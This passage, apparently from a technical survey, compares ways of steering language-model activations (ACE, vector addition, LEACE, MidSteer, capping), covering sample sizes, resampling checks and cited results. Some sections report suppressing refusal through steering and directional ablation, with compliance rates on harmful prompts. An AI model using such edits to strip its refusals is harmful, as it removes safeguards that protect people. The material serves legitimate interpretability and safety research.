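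*COSMIC* includes an experiment in which the model refused both the harmful and the harmless training prompts, so the examples no longer contrasted refusal with compliance. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, told the model to answer everything with the same refusal. The researchers fitted directions from the activations recorded with this system prompt, then tested them on prompts without it.

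The table shows the share of 512 harmless test prompts that each model refused when steered towards refusal. In the "intact" columns, the training sets still differed in behaviour, and only the validation examples used to choose a layer and token had the system prompt. ACE's figures in these columns are the same as in the ordinary setting.

| Model | ACE, intact | ACE, lost | Vector addition, intact | Vector addition, lost |
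|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30% | 30% | 46% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63% | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 66% | 76% | 36% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 76% | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 46% | 100% | 83% |

Without the contrast, ACE was nearly useless on Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-2-27B, and clearly weaker on two other models. Its effect barely changed on the two Llama models, though it was already small on the larger one. Neither method is consistently more robust to losing the contrast. Vector addition did better than ACE on Gemma-2-9B and worse on Qwen2.5-7B.

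*COSMIC* takes the successes as evidence that activations still separate refusal from compliance when every output is a refusal. But the training prompts differed in subject, so r may only have measured how harmful a request was. That direction was evidently enough to trigger refusal in the Llama models but not in Qwen2.5-72B. The system prompt also put the examples in a different format from the test prompts, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of this difference from that of the loss of contrast.

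Another result suggests that r− can become unusable while r remains usable. At alpha = 0, which should prevent refusal, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 84% of harmful test prompts when the contrast was intact and 43% when it was lost. With directional ablation, which does not use r−, compliance instead rose from 63% to 84% when the contrast was lost. This pattern would appear if the system prompt had moved r− towards refusal but left r usable. The evidence is weak because *COSMIC*'s selection rule chose different layers and tokens in different runs, and the 70B model did not show the pattern.

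### Seven ways of eliciting the same behaviour

If the sets differ in the right behaviour, how the prompts bring it out may matter less. Braun tested this for CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. Braun read the activations and added the vector at layer 13, using 36 sets of two-choice questions from the Model-Written Evaluations (Perez and colleagues, 2022). Each set covers one trait or opinion, such as interest in music, conscientiousness, or preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Braun fitted each vector on 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

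The measure of success was the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the answer that does not. A vector works on a question if adding it increases this difference.

The prompts could include an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and the answer already filled in. Using at least one of these three gives seven combinations. Braun read the activation at the answer token if the prompt contained the answer, and at the last token of the prompt otherwise. The formality pseudocode in the previous section uses only an instruction.

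For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. At 0.07, two vectors are almost perpendicular. Braun suggests that the similarities vary partly because the activations were read at different points, since a model about to choose an answer is doing something different from a model that has just given one.

Yet the vectors performed about equally well. Every type moved the answers in the intended direction on average, none was consistently best, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one type were usually easy with the others. But every type moved between 29% and 43% of test questions the wrong way. Which questions responded varied much more from type to type, and for some pairs of types the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated.

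Braun concludes that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training prompts cannot fix poor reliability. The large loss that Xenos and colleagues found does not necessarily contradict this, because they changed the balance of subject matter between the sets, while Braun kept it fixed by using the same questions on both sides of every contrast. Together, the results suggest balancing the sets before refining the wording of the prompts.

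It is unclear how far these findings apply to ACE, which Braun lists among the methods they might not transfer to. Experiments with vector addition don't test r−. Putting an instruction or five worked examples on both sides of a contrast would shift both averages, and this would affect only ACE. All the tests used multiple-choice questions without added instructions or examples, and Braun notes that this format may favour the vectors from prompts with only the answer filled in.

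### Checks before fitting

- Let the model answer a sample of prompts from each set, and confirm that the answers differ in the intended behaviour. With examples that already contain the answer, read the examples instead.
- Compare the sets on length, topic, source and formatting. If a word count or a topic label is enough to tell them apart, rebalance them.
- In multiple-choice data, count how often each letter marks the answer that shows the concept. It should be about half the time.
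- Print one full prompt from each set and one from the intended use, including the template markers, and confirm that the formats match and that the code reads the intended token.
- Set aside some ordinary prompts that lack the concept, in the format of the intended use. After a trial fit, their average level along r should be close to 0, both at the token used for fitting and across the other tokens the edit will change.

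## How many examples are enough

Even with well-chosen examples, the class means differ somewhat from what unlimited examples of the same kind would give. With too few examples, r points partly in a random direction. The number of examples needed depends on how widely activations vary within each class compared with the distance between the classes, so it differs between concepts.

### The sampling error of r

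Let S+ and S− be the covariance matrices of the two classes, which describe how activations spread around each class mean. The trace, tr(S), is the average squared distance of an activation from its class mean. If r̂ is the direction fitted from n+ and n− independent examples, its expected squared error is

error = tr(S+)/n+ + tr(S−)/n−

In thousands of dimensions, a random error is usually almost perpendicular to r. The true r and the error then form the short sides of a right-angled triangle whose long side is r̂, so the cosine similarity between r̂ and r is roughly

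1/√(1 + error/|r|²)

Suppose, for illustration, that |r| is 10 and tr(S) is 4,000 in each class. A typical activation is then about 63 from its class mean, about six times the distance between the means. With 20 examples per class, the error is 200 + 200 = 400, four times |r|², and the cosine is about 0.45. The cosine rises to 0.75 with 100 examples per class and 0.93 with 500. If the class means were twice as far apart, a quarter as many examples would give the same cosines.

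The smaller class contributes most of the error. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction that separates reasoning that finishes from reasoning that loops. For one model, they had 1,381 examples that finished and 51 that did not. With the invented variances above, 1,432 examples split this way would give an error of 81, about the same as 100 examples in each class.

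### Why good pairs need fewer examples

When two examples share a subject, its effect cancels in their difference. The error then depends on how much the differences vary from pair to pair, not on how much the activations vary. If three-quarters of the variance in the illustration comes from subject matter that each pair shares, the total variance of the differences is 2,000, compared with 8,000 for unrelated examples, so pairing achieves the same accuracy with a quarter of the data. The cosine becomes 0.71 with 20 pairs, 0.91 with 100 and 0.98 with 500.

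Pairing does not make r− more accurate, but ACE uses only the component of r− along r. For a fixed direction, that component is the average of one number per example, so estimating it takes little data. If the levels of casual texts have a standard deviation of half the class gap, averaging 100 texts gives a standard error of 0.05 class gaps.

### What a noisy direction does to ACE

In vector addition, adding r̂ once moves an activation along the true r by about the right amount, even with 20 examples per class. The error in r̂ mostly moves the activation perpendicular to r, by about 20 in the unpaired illustration, which is twice the length of r.

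ACE also uses r̂ to measure each activation's current level, so this measurement is inaccurate when r̂ is noisy. The averages of the examples used for fitting always score exactly 0 and 1, however few examples there are, but the averages of new examples score closer together. The new casual average scores above 0 because the peculiarities of the casual examples used for fitting affect both r̂ and r−.

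The table applies this to the unpaired illustration. The last column shows how much of the distance between the two class averages remains after ACE, as a share of the original distance, with both measured along the true r. This share equals 1 minus the square of the cosine.

| Examples per class | Cosine with true r | Length of r̂ | Level of new casual average | Level of new formal average | Class gap left after ACE |
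|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 22.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 13.4 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 44% |
| 500 | 0.93 | 10.8 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 14% |

With 20 examples per class, ACE would set every activation to the same level along the estimated direction r̂, but casual and formal texts would still differ by 80% of the original gap along the true direction. This is only a small improvement on vector addition, which leaves the whole gap at any sample size. A set of examples large enough for vector addition to make a model more formal may so be too small for ACE to make it equally formal on both kinds of text.

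Taking the offset from a separate batch of casual text would correct the casual average, but not the gap between the casual and formal averages. With 20 examples per class, new casual text would then score 0 on average, and new formal text only 0.2.

### ACE and ablation with the same error

Directional ablation leaves the same share of the class gap as ACE, but an error in the direction can do more damage to the rest of the activation. At alpha = 0, ACE removes the projection of v − r− onto r̂, while ablation removes the projection of v. If r− is accurate and r̂ is off by an angle θ, the error in the result is at most sin θ times the length of the vector projected, which is |v − r−| for ACE and |v| for ablation. Ablation's error can therefore be far larger when activations lie far from the origin.

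The two-number model with r− = (3, 4) and r = (2, 0) shows the difference. Adding 100 to the second number of every activation moves r− to (3, 104) and leaves r unchanged. The table shows the effect on the activation (3.2, 102) if the fitted direction is (0.96, 0.28) instead of (1, 0), a tilt of about 16 degrees.

| Edit | With the correct direction | With the tilted direction |
|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | (0, 102) | (−27.2, 93.1) |
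| ACE, alpha = 0 | (3, 102) | (3.6, 102.1) |

Without the extra 100, ACE would make exactly the same error, while ablation would give (−0.3, 1.0) instead of (0, 2).

The example is close to the worst case, because the direction tilts towards the axis along which the activations are far from the origin. In a real model, sampling error is spread over thousands of dimensions, so it usually tilts the direction only slightly towards any one of them. The tilt towards the average activation is larger if the examples vary a lot along the line to it from the origin, as they would if some activations were much longer than others.

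### Two means or a covariance matrix

For activations of 4,096 numbers, ACE estimates two means, or 8,192 numbers. LEACE also needs the activations' covariance matrix, which has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2, or about 8.4 million, distinct entries. These counts don't translate directly into numbers of examples, since every example carries information about all the entries. But a covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 examples shows no variation in more than 3,000 of the 4,096 directions, so LEACE has no information about how activations vary in those directions. A mean has no such threshold and becomes more accurate with each example.

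### Measured results for vector addition

Five studies give evidence on how many examples vector addition needs, though not all of them vary the number systematically. None varies it for ACE, so the evidence for ACE comes from the results for vector addition.

Braun tested how many pairs of activations are needed for a stable direction. For each of 36 sets of two-choice questions, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times at each size, and computed a vector from each. The average cosine similarity between these vectors and the reference was above 0.9 for most behaviours at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable vector in most cases.

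These cosines somewhat overstate accuracy because the subsets come from the same 500 pairs as the reference. By the formula above, a behaviour that just reaches 0.9 at 100 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.87 with the direction from unlimited pairs, so ACE would leave about a quarter of the class gap. At the 250 pairs that Braun normally used, the cosine would be 0.94 and ACE would leave about 11%.

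In a second run, with subsets of 10 to 100 pairs, the directions for behaviours that were easier to steer also settled faster. This makes sense, because differences between paired activations vary little around their average when they all point in a similar direction. A direction that settles slowly therefore suggests both that the set is too small and that the behaviour will be hard to steer. More data fixes only the first problem. In Braun's main experiments, vectors from 250 pairs still moved many test questions the wrong way.

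Three other studies measured the model's output. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, such as personality traits and punctuation habits. They varied the number of examples and the steering strength, and a language model scored the answers. Vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths. With larger sets, results kept improving as the strength rose, and answer quality collapsed at a higher strength than with small sets. Their plot covers only one behaviour, the persona of a vegan advocate.

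Bas and Novak also found that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the sets grew, even though steering improved. The sampling formula predicts both results. In the illustration, r̂ has length 22.4 with 20 examples per class and 10.8 with 500, and the extra length is noise. Without rescaling, adding either vector at a given strength moves activations equally far towards the concept, but the vector from the smaller set also moves them much further in other directions. Bas and Novak recommend collecting more examples over searching for the most extreme contrasts.

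Their standard set also shows why the number of examples can be misleading. It has 200 examples per behaviour, made by combining ten prompts (five that elicit the behaviour and five that do not) with 20 questions. The formula assumes that examples are independent, but many of these share a prompt. If the wording of one prompt has an odd effect, it affects all 20 of that prompt's examples, and adding questions won't average it out.

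The measurement closest to formality comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, a method that uses steering vectors during training. They steered Qwen3-4B between explanations for experts and for beginners. A stronger model rewrote each of Qwen's correct answers in both styles, and the researchers kept only pairs in which both versions were correct and clearly differed in style. The score for expertise rose quickly with the number of pairs and then levelled off, after 100–150 pairs according to the plot's caption but after 20–50 according to the text. They used 200 pairs for each behaviour. Because both versions in each pair correctly answer the same problem, I would not expect unmatched collections to do as well with so few examples.

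Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of Gemma 2 in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They did not test ACE, and the closest method they tested was vector addition with the difference in means. They fitted each method on 6, 12, 36, 72 or 144 labelled responses per concept, then measured how much of the method's full-data improvement each smaller set recovered. On the 9-billion-parameter model, vector addition kept a relatively large share of its effect with a few examples, while several methods that learn by gradient descent needed more.

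In a second, less encouraging test, Yang and colleagues drew five sets of 24 responses per concept and scored the output from 0 to 2 for concept strength, relevance and fluency combined. Vector addition improved the score by an average of 0.21 on the larger model but only 0.03 on the 2-billion-parameter model, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.04 between sets for the same concept. In a separate evaluation with all 144 responses, the smaller model gained 0.22. The two evaluations are not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that 24 responses were too few for that model.

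Nguyen and colleagues compared directions between versions of a model with different shares of the weights removed. For the smallest model, they required at least 50 examples of each outcome, and their detailed comparisons used between 52 and 200 of each. They chose 50 as a working minimum but did not test different numbers, so their work does not show whether 50 is enough.

### Set sizes in work on ACE

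*COSMIC* fitted ACE on 180 prompts per class. Marshall and colleagues took their refusal examples from AdvBench, which lists about 500 harmful requests, so they had at most that many for that class. Siu and colleagues note that steering studies in general have used from 12 to more than 1,000 prompts.

With the invented variances above, 180 unmatched prompts per class would give a cosine of about 0.83. Refusal may well need fewer examples than this suggests, because harmful and harmless requests differ in many ways, so their class means are further apart.

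### A resampling test

A user can test how stable a direction is without knowing the true one. The model computes the activations of the fitting examples only once, and the rest of the test is averaging, so 25 repetitions take little time.

```
repeat 25 times:
    split the examples at random into halves A and B,
        keeping pairs and other related examples together

    r_A = mean(formal in A) - mean(casual in A)
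    r_B = mean(formal in B) - mean(casual in B)
    record cosine(r_A, r_B)

    # Level of new examples on the scale fitted from A
    level(v) = dot(r_A, v - mean(casual in A)) / dot(r_A, r_A)
    record the average level of casual in B    # ideally 0
    record the average level of formal in B    # ideally 1

    # Control
    shuffle the formal and casual labels in A
    refit r_A and record cosine(r_A, r_B) separately
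```

The two halves share no examples, which avoids the overlap in Braun's test. If the directions fitted from each half have an average cosine of c with each other, the direction fitted from all the examples has a cosine of roughly √(2c/(1 + c)) with the true direction. This is 0.82 when c is 0.5, 0.91 when c is 0.7, and 0.97 when c is 0.9. It is higher than c because the full set has twice as many examples as each half, and because c is measured between two noisy directions.

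The levels test what matters most for ACE, which is whether alpha has its intended meaning. If the casual half averages 0.2 and the formal half 0.8, the fitted scale is clearly too noisy for that. The 0.6 gap between the averages estimates the share of the class gap that an edit fitted on half the data would remove. An edit fitted on all the data would remove about 2 × 0.6/(1 + 0.6), or 75%.

The control is necessary because a fairly high cosine can arise by chance. Two random vectors with as many dimensions as Nguyen and colleagues' activations have an average absolute cosine of at most 0.02. But when they shuffled the labels of one model version and compared the resulting direction with the true direction of another, the average cosine was between 0.32 and 0.43. The cutoff for the top 5% of shuffles was between 0.68 and 0.82, depending on the comparison. Presumably this happens because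 activations vary mostly along a few directions, so even meaningless contrasts tend to line up with them. A real c should be well above that cutoff.

Keeping related examples on the same side of a split prevents another false success. If both halves contain the same prompt template or the same customer's letters, their directions will agree partly because of the shared material. Nguyen and colleagues generated many continuations from the same opening text and always put them on the same side. For examples like Bas and Novak's, one should divide the ten prompts between the halves, not the 200 combinations. Splitting by question as well would test whether the direction depends on the particular questions.

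Repeating the test with smaller subsets shows how c changes with the number of examples for that concept. If c is still rising quickly at the full size, more examples should help. If it has levelled off at a low value, the examples are probably less independent than they look.

The direction can be wrong even when c is high. If nearly all the formal examples come from solicitors' letters, both halves will produce a direction that includes legal vocabulary. The test also doesn't measure how stable the model's behaviour is. To check that, one can fit ACE on three to five different subsets, run each edit on the same prompts at alpha = 0 and alpha = 1, and compare the outputs. This takes longer because the model has to generate text, but only this comparison measures the outcome directly. If the results differ between subsets by more than the user can tolerate, the set is too small, even if the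 cosines are high.

### Data for selection and testing

Fitting the edit, choosing the layer and measuring the result should each use separate examples. The layer that scores best during selection does so partly by luck, so its score there overstates how well it works. Siu and colleagues search every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth, which is about nine candidates in a 32-layer model. If all nine actually produced the behaviour half the time, the best-scoring one would appear about 10 percentage points better than it is with 50 selection prompts, and about 5 points better with 200. These figures assume that chance affects each layer's score independently. Neighbouring layers tested on the same prompts tend to succeed and fail together, so the real overestimate is smaller.

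The final test needs prompts that were not used for fitting or selection. For a yes-or-no behaviour that occurs about half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 prompts and 4.4 with 500. Braun's 500 test questions and *COSMIC*'s 512 test prompts are enough to detect differences of several points, but not of one or two. Ratings can need fewer prompts. If formality scores on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 15, 100 prompts are enough to estimate the average to within about 3 points.

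Testing for standardization takes more data because it compares different kinds of prompt. With 100 slangy and 100 formal prompts, the margin of error on the difference between two rates near 50% is about 14 percentage points, and with 400 of each it is about 7. Writing each request in both a slangy and a formal version reduces the noise, because both groups then contain the same requests.

For the formality edit, I would start with 200 matched pairs for fitting, 200 prompts for selection and 400 for the final test, half slangy and half formal. If I had only unmatched collections, I would use at least 500 texts per class at first. The resampling test can then show whether the fitting set needs to be larger.

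## Difference in means compared with other ways to fit an affine edit

ACE moves activations along the difference in means, r, and also uses r to measure how far each one has to move. A different direction could serve either purpose, and some methods use r for one and something else for the other.

### Why the difference in means

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls the difference in means a "widely used estimator" of steering directions. Alternatively, one can train a linear classifier to tell formal texts from casual ones and steer along its weights. That direction usually differs from r, because weights that cancel noise improve classification.

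In the two-number model with r− = (3, 4) and r+ = (5, 4), suppose that within each class the first number has variance 1, the second has variance 4, and their covariance is 1.6. Texts with a high second number then tend to have a high first number too, whether or not they are formal. The linear score that best separates the classes corrects for this by subtracting 0.4 times the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −0.4). Steering along this direction would lower the second number, even though formal texts don't have a lower one on average.

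Nora Belrose gave a theoretical argument for r in a 2023 post on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The argument covers the case where the researcher's labels are imperfect and the model relies on a concept that is related but not identical to the labelled one. The best linear predictor of the model's concept is a score b·v + c, where b is unknown. Belrose assumes only that this score also predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess does, which implies that b·r is positive.

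The proof is by contradiction. The product b·r is the average score of formal texts minus the average score of casual texts. If it were zero or negative, formal texts would score no higher on average than casual ones. With a convex loss, replacing every text's score with its class average cannot increase the average loss. Moving both class averages to the overall average cannot increase it either, because this never lowers a formal score or raises a casual one. Every text then has the same score, so the original predictor was no better than a constant guess.

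Conversely, any b with a positive inner product with r predicts the labels better than a constant guess once it is suitably scaled and shifted. The labels therefore rule out half of all directions but don't show which of the remaining directions the model uses.

Adding a vector u to an activation changes the score by b·u. If u has any part perpendicular to r, some allowed b has a negative enough product with that part to lower the score. Only a u that points along r raises the score for every allowed b. In the example, the model's own concept might have b = (1, 3), which is allowed because its product with r = (2, 0) is positive. Adding the classifier's direction (1, −0.4) then changes the score by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while adding r raises it by 2.

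The theorem assumes a concept with two values, a linear score, and a loss that is convex and never increases as the score moves towards the correct label, which is true of most of the common classification losses. It also assumes the true class means are known, so the guarantee doesn't hold when r is estimated from too few examples. The theorem guarantees only the sign of the change, with no minimum size, because an allowed b stays allowed as it shrinks towards zero.

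Belrose's theorem is about adding a vector. ACE changes the score by (alpha − a(v)) b·r, where a(v) is the activation's current level. The theorem therefore implies that ACE raises the score when the measured level is below alpha and lowers it when the level is above alpha. But it doesn't justify measuring the level along r or putting zero at r−. Only the two conditions in ACE's derivation justify the offset.

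A worst-case argument also doesn't rule out another direction working better in a particular model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions ranging from the classifier's to the difference in means, for truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They adjusted the steering strength for each direction until it changed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount, so that no direction could score better just by disturbing the model more.

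In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best steered it. The best directions for steering were closer to the difference in means, and this held in 59 of 60 combinations when the layer also varied. For sentiment, however, a direction partway between the difference in means and the classifier's direction had a 27–56% stronger effect than the difference in means. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for fitting matched those used for steering.

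Sadeghi and Becker steered by adding a vector, which doesn't require measuring how much of the concept an activation already contains. ACE does require that measurement, and their results suggest that r is a good direction to move activations along but perhaps not the best one for measuring the concept.

### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) separates the two jobs in this way. It starts from the requirement that no linear predictor can recover a concept's label from the edited activations. The paper proves that this is equivalent to making the class averages equal, and also to giving every number in the activation zero covariance with the label, which means the number has no linear tendency to rise or fall with the label.

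For a concept with two values, these covariances are just a multiple of the difference in means. Belrose showed in a second post for EleutherAI that the multiple is p(1 − p), where p is the share of examples with the concept. An affine edit therefore erases the concept exactly when its matrix sends r to zero. Many edits do this, including one that replaces every activation with the same vector. LEACE is the one with the smallest average squared change to the activations:

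v′ = v − W⁺PW(v − m)

Here m is the average of all the activations. The matrix W whitens them, which means that it transforms them so that they vary equally in every direction without correlations. P projects onto the whitened difference in means, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. With two classes, the formula simplifies to

v′ = v − (r·S⁻¹(v − m) / r·S⁻¹r) r

where S is the covariance matrix of all the activations. The fraction is a number, so LEACE moves every activation along r, as ACE does. But it measures the distance along S⁻¹r, which is the direction of the best linear classifier.

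The next table applies this to the two activations from the earlier worked example, assuming the classes are equally common. Both levels are on a scale where r− is 0 and r+ is 1.

| | (4.6, 7) | (3.2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Level measured along r | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Level measured by LEACE | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Result of ACE, alpha = 0.5 | (4, 7) | (4, 2) |
| Result of LEACE | (5.2, 7) | (3.2, 2) |

The first activation looks formal along r, but its high second number predicts a high first number anyway. LEACE adjusts for this and treats the text as fairly casual. The second activation has a low first number, but no lower than its second number predicts for a text halfway between the classes, so LEACE does not change it.

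ACE's projection is orthogonal, so it moves activations onto a surface at right angles to r. LEACE's is generally oblique. The requirement to erase r fixes the direction in which activations move but not the surface they land on, and LEACE uses the surface that keeps the average movement small. In the example, this surface is a line that slopes with the natural correlation between the two numbers, and the average squared change is 1.36, compared with 2 for ACE at alpha = 0.5. The two edits are the same only when r is uncorrelated with every direction perpendicular to it.

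LEACE and ACE also have different centres. LEACE keeps the overall mean m fixed, so the level it sets depends on the mix of examples. Both class averages end up at 0.5 if the classes are equal in size, and at 0.9 if 90% of the examples are formal. ACE at alpha = 0 puts both averages at r− whatever the mix. LEACE makes formal and casual texts linearly indistinguishable, but it has no setting for "not formal".

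The paper's largest test erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun, from the input to every layer of seven language models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method, which has no constant term and ignores correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. Erasing random directions had no effect. Both methods remove the same linear information, so the older one presumably did its extra damage to other features. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the constant term, which ACE also has, from that of the covariance matrix, which ACE lacks.

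### Why LEACE did not improve ACE

Marshall and colleagues tried LEACE in preliminary experiments and found that it "did not improve the standardization effect" and was often harmful. They give no figures and do not explain the cause. More generally, they suggest that imperfect standardization could come from flawed steering vectors or incomplete erasure, and that refusal may need a nonlinear method. The explanations below are conjectures.

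LEACE may have had little to add because ACE already gives both example classes the same average, which is all that linear erasure requires. LEACE's advantage is that it changes the activations less, but this alone does not make different prompts produce the same behaviour.

It may even work against standardization. In the table, ACE gives both activations the same first number, while LEACE leaves them at 5.2 and 3.2. A linear predictor can't use this difference to tell the example classes apart, but a later layer that uses the component along r still receives a different value for each prompt.

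The covariance could also be wrong for most tokens, because Marshall and colleagues fit only on the last prompt token. If the two numbers are correlated there but not at ordinary words, LEACE's correction adds noise to the measurement at those words. Estimating the covariance from too few examples would cause similar errors.

Another possible explanation is that LEACE leaves nonlinear traces of the concept. The research group d_model had AI agents invent erasure algorithms, and reports that these algorithms are better than LEACE at hiding a concept from nonlinear classifiers, with equally small edits. LEACE therefore leaves some information that a small edit could have removed. This might explain why LEACE didn't help, but not why it did harm, since ACE leaves nonlinear traces too.

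### Edits that need to know the input's class

All of these edits apply the same rule to every activation. The plain shift by r, which *Representation Surgery* proves is the least-change edit, is instead applied only to inputs known to be casual. In the example, the shift changes casual activations by an average squared distance of 4 and leaves formal ones unchanged, while ACE at alpha = 1 changes casual ones by 5 and formal ones by 1. The extra 1 in each class is the natural variation along r, which ACE removes because it can't distinguish a casual text from a formal one that looks unusually informal.

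Erasure has a similar shortcut. According to the second EleutherAI post, with known labels and equally sized classes, the eraser that changes activations least moves casual ones up by half of r and formal ones down by the same amount. Because this edit depends on the label, it can leave a nonlinear trace of the label in the activations. In Belrose's preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on such data often recovered the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Belrose expects less trouble in a model whose weights are already fixed, since it can't adapt to those traces. ACE and LEACE can't add information about the label because they compute their output from the activation alone.

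*Representation Surgery* also derives a second edit, which matches the spread of the classes as well as their averages:

v′ = r+ + A(v − r−)

The matrix A transforms the casual activations so that their covariance matrix equals that of the formal ones. If each activation is a single number, A is the formal standard deviation divided by the casual one. If the casual standard deviation is twice the formal one, the edit halves each casual activation's distance from its class average before moving it. This removes one of the differences between the classes that nonlinear layers could still use after the means are matched.

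The paper tested both edits on short biographies. A linear classifier predicted each person's profession from a language model's activations, and the researchers measured how much its success rate differed between men and women. The table shows the typical gap across 28 professions.

| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 0.168 | 0.143 |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 0.093 | 0.133 |
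| Matching means | 0.141 | 0.094 | 0.139 |
| Matching means and covariances | 0.093 | 0.070 | 0.085 |

LEACE and matching the means did about equally well. Matching covariances reduced the gap much further and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. It also mixed the activations of men and women almost completely, with about 52% of an activation's 128 nearest neighbours belonging to the same gender, no more than chance. These results come from a classifier trained on the edited activations, so they do not show how a language model would write with the same edit.

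The paper used both edits to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. Without an edit, a prompt had a 25% chance of producing, in 25 attempts, at least one continuation that an automatic rater scored as toxic. Matching the means cut this to 16%, and matching the covariances too cut it to 9%. The text became somewhat less fluent, with perplexity (how surprising the text is to a larger model) rising from 24.7 to 28.0 with the first edit and 30.7 with the second.

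In practice the class has to be guessed. For the biographies, a small neural network identified gender with 96.8% accuracy. For toxicity, an activation was edited only if it was closer to the toxic average than to the non-toxic one, which worked better than using a classifier. On ACE's scale, this is a cut-off at 0.5. Steering towards formality by the same rule would move a text at level 0.4 to 1.4 and leave a text at 0.6 unchanged, so the text that started out less formal would end up more formal than the other. ACE avoids this by using the measured level instead of a yes-or-no decision.

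### MidSteer and concept switching

Gaintseva and colleagues extend LEACE from erasing a concept to replacing it with another. They start from directional ablation, which is the same as LEACE when activations average zero and vary equally in every direction, because m is then zero and whitening has no effect.

Subtracting the projection twice reflects the activation, which swaps formal and casual. LEACE-Switch is the corresponding edit for activations with any mean and covariance. It reverses the sign of every covariance between the activations and the label while changing the activations as little as possible. On LEACE's measure, the casual average is 0 and the formal average is 1. If the classes are equally common, the reflection is around 0.5, so a text at 0.2 moves to 0.8 and vice versa. If 90% of the examples are formal, the reflection is around 0.9, so the casual average moves from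 0 to 1.8.

People who want formal text rarely want their formal text made casual in exchange. MidSteer makes a one-way switch. It measures how much of the source concept an activation contains, removes that amount, and adds the same amount of the target concept:

v′ = v + (s·S⁻¹(v − m) / s·S⁻¹s)(t − s)

Here s and t are the covariances of the activations with the source and target labels. If t is zero, the formula becomes LEACE. Text that already shows the target concept should contain little of the source concept, so the edit should change its activations little. ACE also moves the source average toward the target without moving the target average, because alpha = 1 sends the casual average to r+ and leaves the formal average at r+.

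An experiment with the image generator SDXL shows the difference between one-way and two-way switching. Gaintseva and colleagues switched horses to motorcycles and used another model to score how well each picture matched the word "motorcycle". On prompts for horses, all the methods raised the score from 49 to about 69. On prompts that already asked for a motorcycle, plain steering lowered the score from 70.7 to 52.9 and LEACE-Switch lowered it to 53.3, while MidSteer left it at 70.7.

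Another experiment was meant to switch Llama 2 7B Chat from toxicity to helpfulness. The table gives the results at the highest strength shown. The last column is an average rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the model could still express four unrelated concepts, such as sarcasm.

| Method | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Plain steering | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
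| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

MidSteer reduced toxicity by about a quarter without harming the unrelated concepts, but it did not make the model more helpful, which was the other half of the intended switch. Its advantage was less clear for switching violence to peace in SDXL. MidSteer cut the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0, while plain steering cut it to 20.8. However, plain steering scored slightly higher on peace (96.5 against 94.0) and changed the pictures less overall.

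"Plain steering" here subtracts a multiple of the activation's own projection, measured from the origin, rather than adding a vector. At strength 5, it turns a component of 1 into −4. LEACE-Switch uses the same multiple but measures from the overall mean and adjusts for covariance. It left unrelated concepts intact where plain steering ruined them, which supports using an affine edit, although the covariance adjustment may explain part of the difference. Gaintseva and colleagues did not test ACE. Their methods also need much more data, with 1,000 samples per concept and 50,000 for the covariance matrix. However, the covariance matrix can be reused for every concept in the same model, and computing it took less than half an hour for a model with 14 billion parameters.

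### Capping

In ACE's notation, activation capping with a minimum level of k gives

v′ = v + max(0, k − a(v)) r

Capping is ACE with alpha = k when the level is below k, and no edit otherwise. With k = 0.5 and levels measured along r, (3.2, 2) becomes (4, 2), while (4.6, 7) does not change. Capping is not affine because the rule changes at the threshold, so one cannot build it into a weight matrix. It also leaves some difference between the classes, so it does not erase the concept.

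Lu and colleagues chose their threshold by measuring 912,000 responses from the default assistant and from the model playing various characters. They tried four percentiles as the minimum and found that the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They had to cap 8 neighbouring layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B because capping a single layer was not enough.

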